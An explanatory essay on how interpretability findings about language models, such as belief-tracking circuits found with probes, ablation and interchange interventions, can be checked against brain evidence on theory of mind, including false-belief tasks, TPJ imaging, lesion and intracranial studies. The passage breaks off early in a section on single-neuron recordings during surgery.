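# Checking Interpretability Findings in Neural Networks Against Brain Mechanisms: The Case of Reasoning About Other Minds

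## What comparing a model with a brain can check

Interpretability is the area of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between input and output. A neural network consists of simple numerical operations, often billions of them, whose settings come from training on examples. No programmer writes down how the trained network does a task, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likens this to reverse engineering a compiled computer program.

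Researchers who look inside neural networks sometimes report finding mechanisms that resemble those in the human brain. Olah's rough note *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* mentions a well-known case. Some units in CLIP, a network trained on images and text together, resemble brain cells that fire for one particular person across very different pictures. How can researchers check such a claim?

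Reasoning about other minds, also called mental-state reasoning or theory of mind, means working out what another person believes, wants or intends, and using that to explain or predict what they do. It is a demanding case for comparing a model with a brain. Researchers have traced candidate belief-tracking circuits in language models in some detail. In the brain, they know which regions take part and have recorded from a few hundred neurons.

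### The false-belief task

Most of the work on both models and brains uses some version of a test that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In an example story, Nadia puts her keys in a drawer and goes out. While she is away, Tom moves the keys to a coat pocket. The question is where Nadia will look first when she comes back for them.

The answer is the drawer, because Nadia can't know that Tom moved the keys. The test works only if her belief is false. If Tom had left the keys alone, a child or a model that ignored what Nadia believes and reported where the keys are would also have answered "the drawer".

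One correct answer still proves little, since the rule "name the first place in the story" gives the same answer. So experimenters add control versions. In one, Nadia watches Tom move the keys, so the right answer becomes the coat pocket. In another, experimenters ask where the keys really are.

### What researchers can do inside a model

A language model represents each word or word fragment of its input as a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers changes step by step. Each number in the list is called a unit. Researchers often treat a unit as the counterpart of a neuron, though the likeness is loose, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. In a model, a circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour, while in a brain the word means identified cells and the connections between them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued early on,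 in *Zoom In*, that people can find meaningful algorithms in a model by studying the connections between its units.

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity across many stories to predict something such as where Nadia thinks the keys are. Neuroscientists have long done the same with brain scans, calling it multi-voxel pattern analysis, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) treats the two methods as essentially equivalent. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a simple network in which a probe recovers information that, by design, has no effect on the output.

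Ablation goes further, because the researcher disables a component, usually by setting its activity to zero, and looks at which behaviour suffers. Some researchers instead substitute the component's average activity or its activity on another input. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reviews evidence that the outcome can depend on this choice, which papers often leave unstated. Ablation can also show that a component matters for the answer without showing what it contributes.

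The interchange intervention tests for a specific content. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Suppose somebody proposes that the network first adds $x$ and $y$, holds the partial sum at some internal location $L_1$, and then adds $z$. Run the network on (1, 2, 3) and it outputs 6. Now run it on (4, 5, 6), copy the activity at $L_1$, and paste it into the run on (1, 2, 3). If $L_1$ really holds the partial sum, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean that the pasted activity made no difference, and an output of 15 would suggest that $L_1$ carries the whole answer. In general, for a base input $(x, y, z)$ and a source input $(x', y', z')$, the hypothesis predicts

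$$\text{output after the swap} = x' + y' + z.$$

If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, the location has the hypothesized causal role. In real models, it rarely holds for every pair, so researchers report the proportion of pairs for which it does.

The same method can be applied to the story about Nadia. In a second story, she leaves her keys in a box instead of the drawer, and Tom again moves them to the coat pocket. The researcher copies the activity that supposedly holds her belief from the second story into the first. The model should now answer that Nadia will look in the box, but still answer that the keys are really in the coat pocket. If both answers changed, the researcher would have moved something broader than a belief.

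### What researchers can do in a brain

The brain methods differ enormously in how much tissue they cover. The figures below are rough, and equipment varies.

| Method | What it records or changes | Scale in space | Scale in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional MRI (fMRI) | Blood oxygen, which changes after nearby neurons become active | Cubes two or three millimetres wide, each with hundreds of thousands of neurons; covers the whole brain | Seconds |
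| Intracranial recording | Combined voltage around electrodes that surgeons place on or in a patient's brain | A few millimetres around each contact; thousands of neurons or more | Milliseconds |
| Single-neuron recording | Electrical spikes of individual cells next to a very fine electrode | One cell at a time, usually tens of cells per session | Milliseconds |
| Lesion | What a person can no longer do after a stroke, injury or operation | Often centimetres, with borders that no experimenter chose | Lasting |
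| Brain stimulation | Behaviour after a magnetic pulse or an electric current | Roughly a centimetre or more from outside the head; millimetres from an implanted electrode | Milliseconds to minutes |

Brain scans and electrode recordings observe activity, whereas lesions and stimulation change the brain and are therefore the human counterparts of ablation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes this distinction for models, where probing gives evidence of association and ablation or patching gives evidence of cause. The distinction applies equally to brains. For example, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that scans show parts of the prefrontal cortex active while people deceive, and that scientists still dispute whether those parts cause the deception.

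Researchers can do far more with a network than any method lets them do with a brain. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages. Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of inputs without noise, and the units don't change between experiments. They can also read every connection and its strength, whereas even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would leave out how strongly one cell affects another and whether it excites or inhibits it. They can silence any unit, set it to any value, or rewrite parts of a circuit. They can start from random noise and adjust an image until it strongly activates a chosen unit, which helps distinguish a dog-head detector from an ear detector. Different laboratories can also study the same network, whereas a neuroscientist who reports an interesting cell will soon lose access to it.

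One of the advantages Olah lists applies less well to large language models than to image networks. Image networks reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, which reduces the number of distinct units. He compares about 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex, with roughly 1,000 units for early vision in the image network InceptionV1, few enough for people to study every one. Nobody can study every unit of a large language model this way. Another advantage, that researchers can all study the same network, requires a model whose weights are public. The other advantages still hold, and they explain why a claim about a model's mechanism can rest on thousands of exact interventions, while a claim about the matching human mechanism may rest on measurements of blood flow.

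### Two claims that often travel together

Suppose a researcher announces that a language model uses a certain group of units to keep track of Nadia's belief, just as people do. The researcher is claiming both that this interpretation correctly describes how the model arrives at its answer and that people arrive at theirs in the same way. The first claim could be true even if people do something else.

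Interventions can test the interpretation without any brain data. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama, a language model from Meta, reasons about cyclic concepts such as months and weekdays. It proposes that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition and tests this with interchange interventions. Whether this account of Llama is right doesn't depend on how people do the same sums.

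A single successful intervention isn't enough to show how the unmodified model works. The activity that a researcher pastes in may switch on a normally dormant pathway, changing the answer as predicted even though the model never uses that pathway on its own. *Position* (2026) lists the absence of such pathways among the assumptions behind activation patching, the general practice of copying activity between runs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) uses a worked counterexample to show that an account of the unmodified model can be wrong even when the label on a component looks right and the intervention succeeds.

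*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out a pattern of results that would make an interpretation convincing: copying the activity back restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effects carry over to examples not used in the search. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds a test of whether a circuit is enough by itself, which overwrites everything outside the circuit with activity from a run on an altered input and checks whether the behaviour survives. These tests are all run on the model itself, and their results determine whether an interpretation is convincing, regardless of how well it matches brain scans.

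A brain comparison is still necessary for the claim about people. It can also suggest what to look for in a model, since an interchange intervention starts from a hypothesis, and Geiger and colleagues note that candidates can come from linguistics and cognitive science. Ideas from computer science have helped explain the brain too. Computer scientists developed temporal difference learning, a method of learning from errors in predicted reward, mainly for planning problems. As He and colleagues recount, it then became a successful description of how animals learn, and neuroscientists found neurons whose activity encodes the prediction error. According to *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), interpretability should produce many more hypotheses that neuroscientists can test, and a model's mechanism can be instructive even where the brain's differs.

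Comparing a model with a brain might also help predict the model's failures, though this is more speculative. If a model and people shared a mechanism, decades of data on human mistakes would suggest where the model is likely to fail in cases its researchers haven't tried. That inference is only as good as the evidence that they share a mechanism, and "sharing" can mean several things.

### Four grades of similarity

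The comparison of brains and networks by He and colleagues uses three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr: what a system computes, by what steps and representations, and in what physical parts. They illustrate the levels with cash registers, which all add, though one may work in decimal and another in binary, and either procedure can run on mechanical wheels or on a chip. For claims about models and brains, splitting the middle level in two is useful and gives four grades of similarity: same behaviour, similar representations, same algorithm, and same circuit.

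Two systems that each get 80% of false-belief stories right may fail on different stories, so equal average scores don't establish that they behave the same way. Establishing that requires matched items and controls, including unusual cases where strategies that usually give the same answer give different ones. In an example from vision described by He et al., researchers made pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. Image networks relied more on texture than on shape, which ordinary accuracy figures had not revealed.

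To check whether a model and a brain have similar representations, researchers need internal recordings from both on the same stimuli. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), a common method, they measure how similar each system's activity is for every pair of stimuli, then correlate the two sets of similarities. Another common method is to fit an encoding model, which predicts recorded brain activity from the model's activity. A high score means that the two systems draw similar distinctions among the stimuli, but it doesn't show how either system computes them.

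Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, show that networks can have near-identical similarity scores but different internal organisation. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, 20 in the ordinary way and 20 with an extra training term that pushed internal units to specialise in one digit each. Both kinds were about 98.5% accurate. Compared with ordinary networks, the RSA score was 0.958 for other ordinary networks and 0.961 for specialised ones, and a second standard measure, CKA, gave 0.976 for both. But their own measure of how the units are organised fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialised networks also used more separate pathways for different digits and classified slightly fewer blurred images correctly (28% against 32%). These were toy networks and the difference was introduced deliberately, so the result doesn't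 show how often this happens in practice.

Two systems use the same algorithm if they compute the same intermediate quantities in the same order and combine them in the same way. Interchange interventions test this in models by copying an intermediate result from one run into another. Geiger and colleagues applied them to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A network based on the language model BERT scored 88% on a difficult test set and partly matched a tree-shaped logical procedure, while an older type of network scored 46% and showed no such structure. Researchers can't copy a partial result from one person's brain into another's, so the human evidence must be indirect: recordings that follow an intermediate quantity over time, errors that only one algorithm would produce, or stimulation that disrupts one step but not the next. Decoding alone is not enough,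 because it shows what information is present but not how the brain uses it.

The claim that a model and a brain use the same circuit requires the most evidence. The parts and their connections must correspond, and damage to corresponding parts should have corresponding effects. In animals, optogenetics (switching chosen neurons on or off with light) makes some of these tests possible. The methods for studying humans in the table above do not identify a complete circuit, and a lesion several centimetres wide is a poor match for removing ten components from a model.

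No amount of evidence for one grade establishes the next. The gap between representation and algorithm may be narrower than it looks, though. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that a few simple biological constraints, such as limited energy and firing rates that cannot go below zero, largely determine which algorithm a network learns. Networks that must solve the task under those constraints predict brain responses down to the tuning of single neurons, and that tuning reveals the algorithm. The argument covers networks with such constraints built in, so inferring a shared algorithm from a match in an ordinary language model would need separate justification.

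### When a model and a brain share a mechanism

No two people's brains match in every physical detail, so "same circuit" must allow some physical differences. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) gives the most developed account of which differences to allow. It starts from the 2011 criterion of the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver, that a model explains a phenomenon when its variables correspond to identifiable parts and activities of the real mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among the parts. Cao and Yamins add two requirements.

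The model must run, producing the behaviour in question when given new inputs of the kind the real system receives. This limits how much detail a modeller can leave out. A diagram with one box for each visual area may be a fair summary of the anatomy, but it cannot sort photographs into cats and cars. The modeller can still leave out detail that makes no difference to the behaviour. For example, the fact that drugs don't work on an artificial network doesn't count against it as a model of fast object recognition.

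The other requirement deals with the fact that brains differ. No neuron-by-neuron pairing exists between two monkeys' higher visual areas, so neuroscientists who want to predict one animal's responses from another's have to allow some kind of transformation. Often they take it to be linear. The response of neuron $i$ in the target animal $T$ to a stimulus $x$ is then a weighted sum of the responses of the neurons in the source animal $S$:

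$$n_i^{T}(x) = \sum_j a_{ji}\, n_j^{S}(x).$$

Cao and Yamins propose mapping a model to an animal's brain with the same class of transformation that maps one animal's brain to another's. The model's units take the place of the source animal's neurons, and the mapping can be no more flexible than it would be between two animals.

In one of Cao and Yamins's examples, a seven-layer network accurately reproduces how a certain type of cortical neuron responds to its inputs, but it doesn't count as a model of the cell's mechanism because nothing in the cell corresponds to the seven layers. Image-recognition networks do better as models of the visual pathway. Their later layers account for about half the variance in the responses of inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway, and their earlier layers best match earlier areas. Cao and Yamins put the share for inferior temporal cortex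 near 87% after allowing for differences between animals, but they rely on unpublished results, and the rounded correlations they quote give a figure closer to 78%.

Cao and Yamins's account has two weaknesses that matter for claims about circuits. First, they acknowledge that a linear mapping may be too generous. For instance, it can change the share of cells that respond selectively to faces, which is fairly stable in real brains. Bertram and colleagues built this sort of difference into their digit networks, and a measure that only allows one network's activity to be rotated onto another's barely detected it (0.950 against 0.941). Second, the account relies on predicting responses, while Kaplan and Craver's criterion requires matching causal relations. Good prediction supports such a match, but intervening on both the model and the brain would test it more directly.

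Cao and Yamins also doubt that every brain system can be described at Marr's middle level by a short, readable algorithm with psychologically meaningful steps. If they are right, "same algorithm" could be the wrong thing to look for in some cases, and a researcher who finds a tidy belief-tracking procedure in a model should not assume that the brain has a comparable one.

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, including Cao and Yamins, put the account into practice in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025). They looked for the strictest class of mappings that still predicts one subject's responses from another's as accurately as possible. Among artificial networks that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data, a linear mapping did only moderately well because of the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies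 to its summed input. A mapping that undid this step, fitted the linear part and then reapplied the step predicted responses more accurately and was better at telling layers apart. An approximate version also helped with recordings from 31 mice.

The team also required mapping in both directions, since for any two animals, each one's brain activity should predict the other's. When they predicted human scans from several candidate models of vision, the models performed similarly. When they predicted the models' activity from the scans, the models differed clearly, because a model may contain features that have no counterpart in the brain, and a test that only predicts scans from the model can miss them.

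With human fMRI, though, accounting for the activation function brought no noticeable gain over a plain linear mapping. The researchers suggest that the scans may be too coarse to show its effect. Those data covered seven visual areas and 1,000 photographs, and vision is one of the best-understood systems in the brain. Most of what we know about how people reason about beliefs also comes from fMRI, so the same limit may apply there.

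## Which brain regions people use to reason about mental states

When someone in a scanner reads about Nadia and her keys, much of the brain is active, because the reader is also looking at letters, following sentences and remembering where things are. To find the regions that deal with Nadia's belief, researchers give the same person a control task that requires everything the story does except thinking about a belief, and look for regions that respond more to the story than to the control. The meaning of the result depends on how well they choose the control.

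### Why the control is a story about a photograph

Early imaging studies compared stories about false beliefs with stories in which a character acts on a true belief. The temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, responded strongly to both, and some researchers concluded that it has no special role in reasoning about minds. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003) objected in *People thinking about thinking people* that a region for reasoning about minds should respond to both kinds of story, because readers have to think about a character's mind even when the character is right.

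The researchers needed a story with the same logic but without a mind in it, and psychologists who study children had already invented one. Someone photographs an apple hanging on a branch, and while the film is developing, the wind blows the apple to the ground. The reader is asked where the apple is in the finished photograph. To answer "on the branch", the reader has to ignore where the apple is now and use an out-of-date record, much as with Nadia's keys, except that the record is a photograph instead of a belief.

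A localizer is a pair of conditions that researchers compare to pick out a set of brain regions. The pairing of false beliefs with false photographs became the standard localizer for mental-state reasoning, and researchers have since tried it on language models.

The two stories don't match perfectly. Nadia is wrong about where her keys are now, whereas the photograph isn't strictly false, since it correctly shows where the apple was when the picture was taken. Arioli, Cattaneo and colleagues (2023) add, in *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing*, that the reader and the character disagree in the belief story, and that there is no evidence that a mismatch between a photograph and reality controls for a disagreement between two people.

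### What the first experiments found

In Saxe and Kanwisher's first experiment, 25 people read stories about false beliefs and stories about hidden physical processes (rather than photographs), such as a pot of water left on low heat overnight that is empty by morning. Both kinds took about the same time to read (6.4 and 6.5 seconds). In 22 of the 25 people, part of the TPJ responded more to the belief stories. This part also responded more to stories about ordinary human actions without false beliefs than to descriptions of objects.

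A second experiment used the photograph stories and included 28 people, seven of whom had also taken part in the first. In the 21 who had whole-brain scans, several regions responded more to the belief stories than to the photograph stories: the TPJ on both sides, the precuneus and posterior cingulate (towards the back of the brain's inner surface), the front of the right superior temporal sulcus (a groove along the side of the brain) and the medial prefrontal cortex (the inner part of the frontal lobe).

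Difficulty is unlikely to explain the stronger response to belief stories in the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), because people took longer to answer the photograph questions (2.8 seconds against 2.6). The TPJ also responded to photograph stories. In the seven people who did both experiments, activity in the part of the TPJ identified in the first experiment was 1.6% above baseline for belief stories and 0.7% above it for photograph stories.

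Half of the participants also read about what people looked like and what they wanted. The TPJ responded no more to descriptions of people's appearance than to facts about objects such as planets, but it responded more to desires. So a person's presence in the story isn't enough to explain the TPJ's activity.

*It's the Thought That Counts* (Saxe and Powell, 2006) then tested whether the TPJ responds to any inner state or mainly to thoughts. Twelve people did the photograph localizer, then read short passages about someone's thoughts (Nicky works out which flight must be his sister's), bodily sensations (Sheila has skipped breakfast and is starving) or appearance. In the right TPJ, the average signal change was 0.61% for thoughts, 0.09% for sensations and −0.16% for appearance. The left TPJ and the posterior cingulate also responded most to thoughts.

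Saxe and Powell found no significant difference between the medial prefrontal cortex's responses to thoughts and to sensations, and they suggest that this area handles social information more generally. Its response pattern did differ significantly from that of the right TPJ. But even with a relaxed threshold, they could locate each medial prefrontal region in only seven or eight of the 12 people, so they could easily have missed a modest preference for thoughts.

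### The mentalizing network

Other laboratories repeatedly found much the same regions using different stories, cartoons and scanners. Saxe, in a chapter on the right TPJ, calls this agreement remarkable. Koster-Hale and Saxe show the average response of 63 people to the photograph localizer, in which the TPJ, medial parietal cortex, medial prefrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes again stand out. Researchers call these regions the mentalizing network.

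Imaging studies are often small, and one way to pool them is a coordinate-based meta-analysis, which tests whether the peak locations they report cluster more tightly than randomly scattered points would. Arioli and colleagues narrowed 2,013 search results on false-belief tasks to 34 experiments (769 people) that compared beliefs with physical or perceptual events, and 17 experiments (323 people) that compared false beliefs with true ones.

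Most of these studies used stories or cartoons about beliefs. Would other tests of mental-state reasoning point to the same places? Schurz and Perner (2015), in *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind*, draw on an earlier meta-analysis, by Schurz and others, of the six most common types of task:

- answering questions about false beliefs, with false photographs as the control
- judging whether a trait such as "nervous" could describe a person
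- playing a strategic game against a human and not a computer
- watching animated triangles that seem to interact
- judging someone's mental state from a photograph of the eyes
- predicting what a cartoon character will do next from the character's intentions

The pooled studies show the familiar network, but only two regions are active across all six types of task: the rear part of the TPJ on both sides, and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC), the upper inner part of the frontal lobe. A researcher who compares a model with "the mentalizing network" therefore has to say which task defined the network.

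### What happens when the TPJ is damaged or stimulated

Researchers have to use lesion and stimulation studies, rather than scans, to learn whether belief reasoning needs the TPJ. In *Left temporoparietal junction is necessary for representing someone else's belief*, Samson, Apperly and colleagues (2004) found that three patients with damage to the left TPJ had trouble reasoning about other people's beliefs. The standard view at the time was that this reasoning depends on the frontal lobes, and Samson and colleagues concluded that the left TPJ is also necessary.

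Patients might fail a false-belief question simply because they know where the keys really are and cannot stop themselves from giving that answer. *Seeing it my way* (Samson, Apperly and colleagues, 2005) reports that the three patients had trouble with beliefs even in tasks that put less demand on suppressing their own point of view. Another patient, WBA, had trouble specifically with suppressing a personal point of view. Together, the cases suggest that ignoring what you know and working out what someone else believes depend on different parts of the brain.

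However, this evidence comes from only three patients, and their damage was on the left, whereas many of the strongest claims from imaging concern the right TPJ. *The Role of the Right Temporoparietal Junction in the Control of Imitation* says that causal evidence on switching between one's own view and another person's is scarce and that the lesion evidence is mixed.

Magnetic stimulation lets researchers test a brain region without finding patients who have damage there. Saxe, in *Theory of mind neural basis*, reports that stimulation studies implicate the same regions as fMRI. This agreement doesn't establish what each region contributes. Arioli and colleagues cite some experiments in which stimulating the TPJ changed how people handled a conflict between themselves and someone else, and others in which it didn't change measures of how people represented others' actions or mental states.

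That fits poorly with the three patients, whose trouble with beliefs seemed to go beyond such conflicts. Brief stimulation may be too weak to disrupt belief reasoning, or the lesions may also have damaged neighbouring tissue that does something else. Either way, the causal evidence that the TPJ plays a role is stronger than the causal evidence for any account of what it does.

### When each region becomes active

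fMRI is too slow to show which region responds first. Tan, Daitch and colleagues (2022), in *Electrocorticographic evidence of a common neurocognitive sequence for mentalizing*, recorded from 16 people who already had electrodes on the surface of the brain for epilepsy treatment. There were 2,125 recording sites, 555 of them in the regions of interest. Participants marked statements as true or false. Some statements were about themselves ("I am honest"), some were about a neighbour, and some were sums.

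The researchers measured high-frequency activity, which reflects how much the neurons near an electrode fire. The table gives the average time at which each region's activity first rose after a statement about a person appeared. It also gives the share of responding sites that the researchers classed as specific to mentalizing because they didn't respond to arithmetic and were more active for statements about people.

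| Region | Average onset (milliseconds) | Sites specific to mentalizing |
|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex | 101 | 1% |
| TPJ | 303 | 38% |
| Anterior temporal lobe | 316 | 32% |
| Posteromedial cortex (includes the posterior cingulate) | 322 | 58% |
| Anteromedial prefrontal cortex | 465 | 87% |
| Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC) | 466 | 94% |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 537 | 100% |

The TPJ, the anterior temporal lobe and the posteromedial cortex became active at about the same time, with no significant differences in timing. The medial prefrontal regions followed roughly 150 milliseconds later. Most regions were then active together for much of the trial, rather than each finishing before the next began. People took well over two seconds to answer, and activity in the dmPFC ended shortly before they responded.

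The low figure for the TPJ is surprising if the region specialises in reasoning about other people's thoughts. Tan and colleagues suggest that the TPJ quickly builds a picture of the situation, and that explicit reasoning about beliefs happens later, in the dmPFC. They found that the dmPFC was the only region whose activity predicted whether someone would answer "true" or "false", although they didn't correct that result for the number of tests.

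But these participants judged personality traits, and the task included no stories about people with mistaken beliefs. The control task also had a weakness. Sums differ from sentences about a neighbour in language as well as subject, so a site that is active for the sentences but not the sums could be processing the meaning of words. And the order in which regions become active doesn't show that the later ones depend on input from the earlier ones.

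Researchers at the University of Calgary have recorded from the TPJ during a task closer to Nadia's case. So far the work consists of two conference abstracts. In the 2025 abstract, *The Role of the Temporoparietal Junction in Theory of Mind* (Soni, Kam and Girgis, 2025), 13 epilepsy patients read stories and answered questions about characters' mental states, along with control questions. High-frequency activity in the TPJ was greater for the mental-state questions than for the control questions. It was also greater in the TPJ than in the insula, a deeper brain region used for comparison.

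The following year, Soni, Federico and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Profile of the Temporoparietal Junction in Theory of Mind*, reported on 14 patients, possibly including some of the same people. They found more selective sites in the temporal part of the TPJ than in the parietal part. The timing of TPJ activity also differed between questions about what one character thinks and questions about what one character thinks another thinks. The abstracts give no onset times or counts of sites, so we can't yet tell whether reasoning about beliefs follows the same sequence as Tan and colleagues' personality judgements.

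### What does the TPJ compute?

Saxe and Kanwisher propose that part of the TPJ represents what other people think. The main alternatives are that it shifts attention, makes and corrects predictions, or distinguishes one's own view from someone else's. None of these functions has to be specific to minds. If the region mainly shifts attention, for example, it would help people reason about beliefs in the same way it helps them notice a sudden noise.

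For each of these accounts, Schurz and Perner worked out which of the six types of task should produce more activity than their controls, and checked these predictions against the meta-analysis. The table shows the six accounts that make a specific proposal about the TPJ.

| What the TPJ does | Tasks predicted to activate it | Tasks that activated it against prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Represents thoughts and beliefs | All except eyes | Eyes |
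| Infers mental states that can't be seen in behaviour | False beliefs, traits, games, cartoons | Animations, eyes |
| Infers passing mental states, such as immediate goals | All except traits | Traits |
| Handles differences in perspective (upper part of the TPJ only) | False beliefs, traits | None |
| Makes and corrects predictions about outside events | False beliefs, games, animations | Eyes, cartoons |
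| Shifts attention to something important | Games | The other five |

The perspective account does best, but Perner helped develop it, and he and Schurz call their prediction about traits tentative. They made no clear prediction for games under the perspective account, or for traits under the prediction account. For the belief account, they had to assume that people reason about true beliefs whenever they explain an intentional action. Someone else could have derived different predictions from the same theories.

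Vague accounts also fit the evidence more easily. One proposal is that the medial prefrontal cortex takes part in all reflection about mental states. The meta-analysis fully supports this, but as Schurz and Perner note, the proposal explains almost nothing about how the reflection works.

Of the explanations in the table, attention fits the results least well. Schurz and Perner see no competition between more and less noticeable information in the tasks with animations, cartoons and eyes, so attention shouldn't shift. They think judging traits means attending to two things at once. For false beliefs, their prediction depends on the comparison with the photograph task. Readers have to shift attention from where the keys are to where Nadia thinks they are, and in the photograph task they have to shift it from the apple's place on the ground to its place on the branch. If the two shifts are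 equally demanding, they cancel out when researchers subtract one condition from the other, and attention can't explain the remaining difference. A supporter of the attention account could reply that a person's mistake draws attention more strongly than an old photograph does.

Two other studies make that reply less convincing. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues report in *Distinct regions of right temporo-parietal junction* that the two functions occupy separate parts of the right TPJ. Young and colleagues (2010) compared stories about mental states with stories about physical events, and varied whether the content was expected. The mentalizing regions responded to mental content whether or not it was expected. A region that mainly reacts to the unexpected, whether to redirect attention or to correct a prediction, should have responded more to unexpected stories of both kinds.

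The idea that the TPJ keeps one's own view apart from other people's is harder to dismiss. Arioli and colleagues tested it with the 17 experiments that compared false beliefs with true ones. The character has a belief in both conditions, but only the false belief conflicts with what the participant knows. Across these experiments, the left TPJ was more active for false beliefs. Across 15 experiments on actions, the right TPJ was more active when participants performed a different action from the one they were watching than when the two actions matched.

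Conflict between self and other does seem to matter, but if one mechanism handled every such conflict, it would be odd for beliefs to involve the left side and actions the right. Some individual studies also found no more TPJ activity for false beliefs than for true ones. And the TPJ responds even when there is hardly any conflict. In one of Saxe and Kanwisher's stories, a crane blocks the pavement and Jane takes a detour, as the reader would. Stories of this kind still produced more TPJ activity than descriptions of objects. A mechanism that only detects disagreement can't explain that result, though it might explain why false beliefs sometimes produce more activity than true ones.

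Several of these accounts may be right about different parts of the TPJ. The name covers a large area with no agreed border, and Schurz and Perner complain that many theories define it loosely. Saxe and Kanwisher suggested in 2003 that it might have separate subregions for attention and mental states. The recordings by Tan and colleagues and the Calgary group also suggest that the area is mixed. Averaging over it could make the work of several small populations of neurons look like the work of one region.

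### Mental-state reasoning and language

Participants in most of these experiments read stories, so the brain's language regions could be doing some of the reasoning. Knowing whether they do would help researchers decide which part of the brain to compare a language model with.

The language network consists of regions, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. In *No evidence of theory of mind reasoning in the human language network*, Shain, Paunov and colleagues (2022) scanned 151 people while they did the photograph localizer. All of the network's core regions responded more to the false-belief stories than to the photograph stories, which at first sight suggests that the network reasons about minds.

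But the two sets of stories also differ in their language. The researchers measured how unpredictable each word was given the words before it (its surprisal), and how far apart related words were in a sentence. According to a conference summary of the study, controlling for such differences shrank the effect by 84%. Statistical controls can miss some differences, so the researchers also showed participants a short film and compared brain activity during scenes that call for thinking about a character's mind with activity during other scenes. The effect was absent in this task, which didn't depend on language.

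Paunov, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, reached a similar conclusion without using isolated test stories. They scanned 43 people who listened to stories and dialogues, watched films without speech, or listened to an explanatory text. For each brain region, they measured how closely each person's activity over time correlated with the average of everyone else's. A high correlation means the region responds to something in the material.

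Activity in the mentalizing network tracked material about people's mental states whether or not it contained language, but tracked the explanatory text only weakly. Activity in the language network tracked speech more closely than the silent films, and also tracked the explanatory text reliably. The explanatory text was the only one without mental-state content, so part of the difference could be due to that particular text. But evidence from brain damage also supports a distinction between language and reasoning about mental states, since some people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language, can still reason about mental states in tests that don't use words.

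Paunov, Blank and Fedorenko (2019), in *Functionally distinct language and Theory of Mind networks*, found that activity in the two networks tends to rise and fall together even though they are distinct. *The Role of the Right Language Network and the Multiple‐Demand Network*, a meta-analysis of 561 imaging studies, discusses an earlier finding that mental-state reasoning and the processing of word meaning overlap in the right TPJ and the right anterior temporal lobe. It isn't clear whether mental-state reasoning relies on word meaning in these regions, or whether the studies of word meaning used sentences about people and so prompted some mental-state reasoning.

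If a language model's activity predicted activity in the human language network very well, that would be evidence about how the model processes language. It wouldn't show that the model reasons about minds as people do, because people seem to do most of that reasoning outside the language network. To support a claim about belief reasoning, researchers would need to compare the model's activity with activity in the mentalizing network.

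Surprisal is a more serious problem for language models than for people because models learn by predicting the next word, so a difference in how predictable the words are could easily affect many of their units. Units that respond more to belief stories than to photograph stories might be responding to that difference. Researchers could check for this in people with a film, but with a model that only takes text, they have to match the stories for predictability or write new ones in which belief varies independently of wording.

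People can lose much of their language and still reason about minds, but we can't infer from this whether a trained model will have separate parts for the two. A text-only model learns about minds entirely through language, so it might use the same units for both, and only experiments on the model can show whether it does.

The human evidence provides locations, a rough order of activity in a related task, and some reason to think that belief reasoning needs the left TPJ, but it doesn't reveal the algorithm. The brain has to register that Nadia was away when Tom moved the keys, keep her version of events alongside the real one, and use the right version when the question comes. No study using scans, lesions or surface electrodes has yet shown how it does any of this. If researchers find a model circuit that carries out those steps, this evidence can't confirm or rule out that people do it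 the same way.

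## What single-neuron recordings show, and what has not been measured

A brain scan can't show whether individual neurons respond to Nadia's belief or whether a whole region is more active during the story. To find out, researchers have to record from single neurons, which they can do in people only when a patient needs brain surgery anyway.

### Recording during surgery

Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021), in *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, worked with patients at Massachusetts General Hospital who were about to receive deep brain stimulators, implants that treat movement disorders with electric pulses. Surgeons keep these patients awake and use microelectrodes to find the right spot for the implant. On the way, the electrodes pass through the superior frontal gyrus, a ridge along the top of the frontal lobe. The researchers paused there, advanced five electrodes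 in tiny steps until they picked up individual cells, and waited four or five minutes to check that the signals were stable. They didn't choose cells based on whether the cells responded to the task.

Fifteen patients took part. The researchers recorded from 212 neurons in eleven patients during the main task, and from another 112 neurons in the other four during additional control tasks. That is why Massachusetts General Hospital's summary, *Single Neurons Identified That Support Social Reasoning*, mentions both 15 patients and 11. Of the eleven, seven had essential tremor, three had Parkinson's disease and one had dystonia (involuntary muscle contractions). The researchers excluded candidates whose cognitive scores were far from the average for their age.

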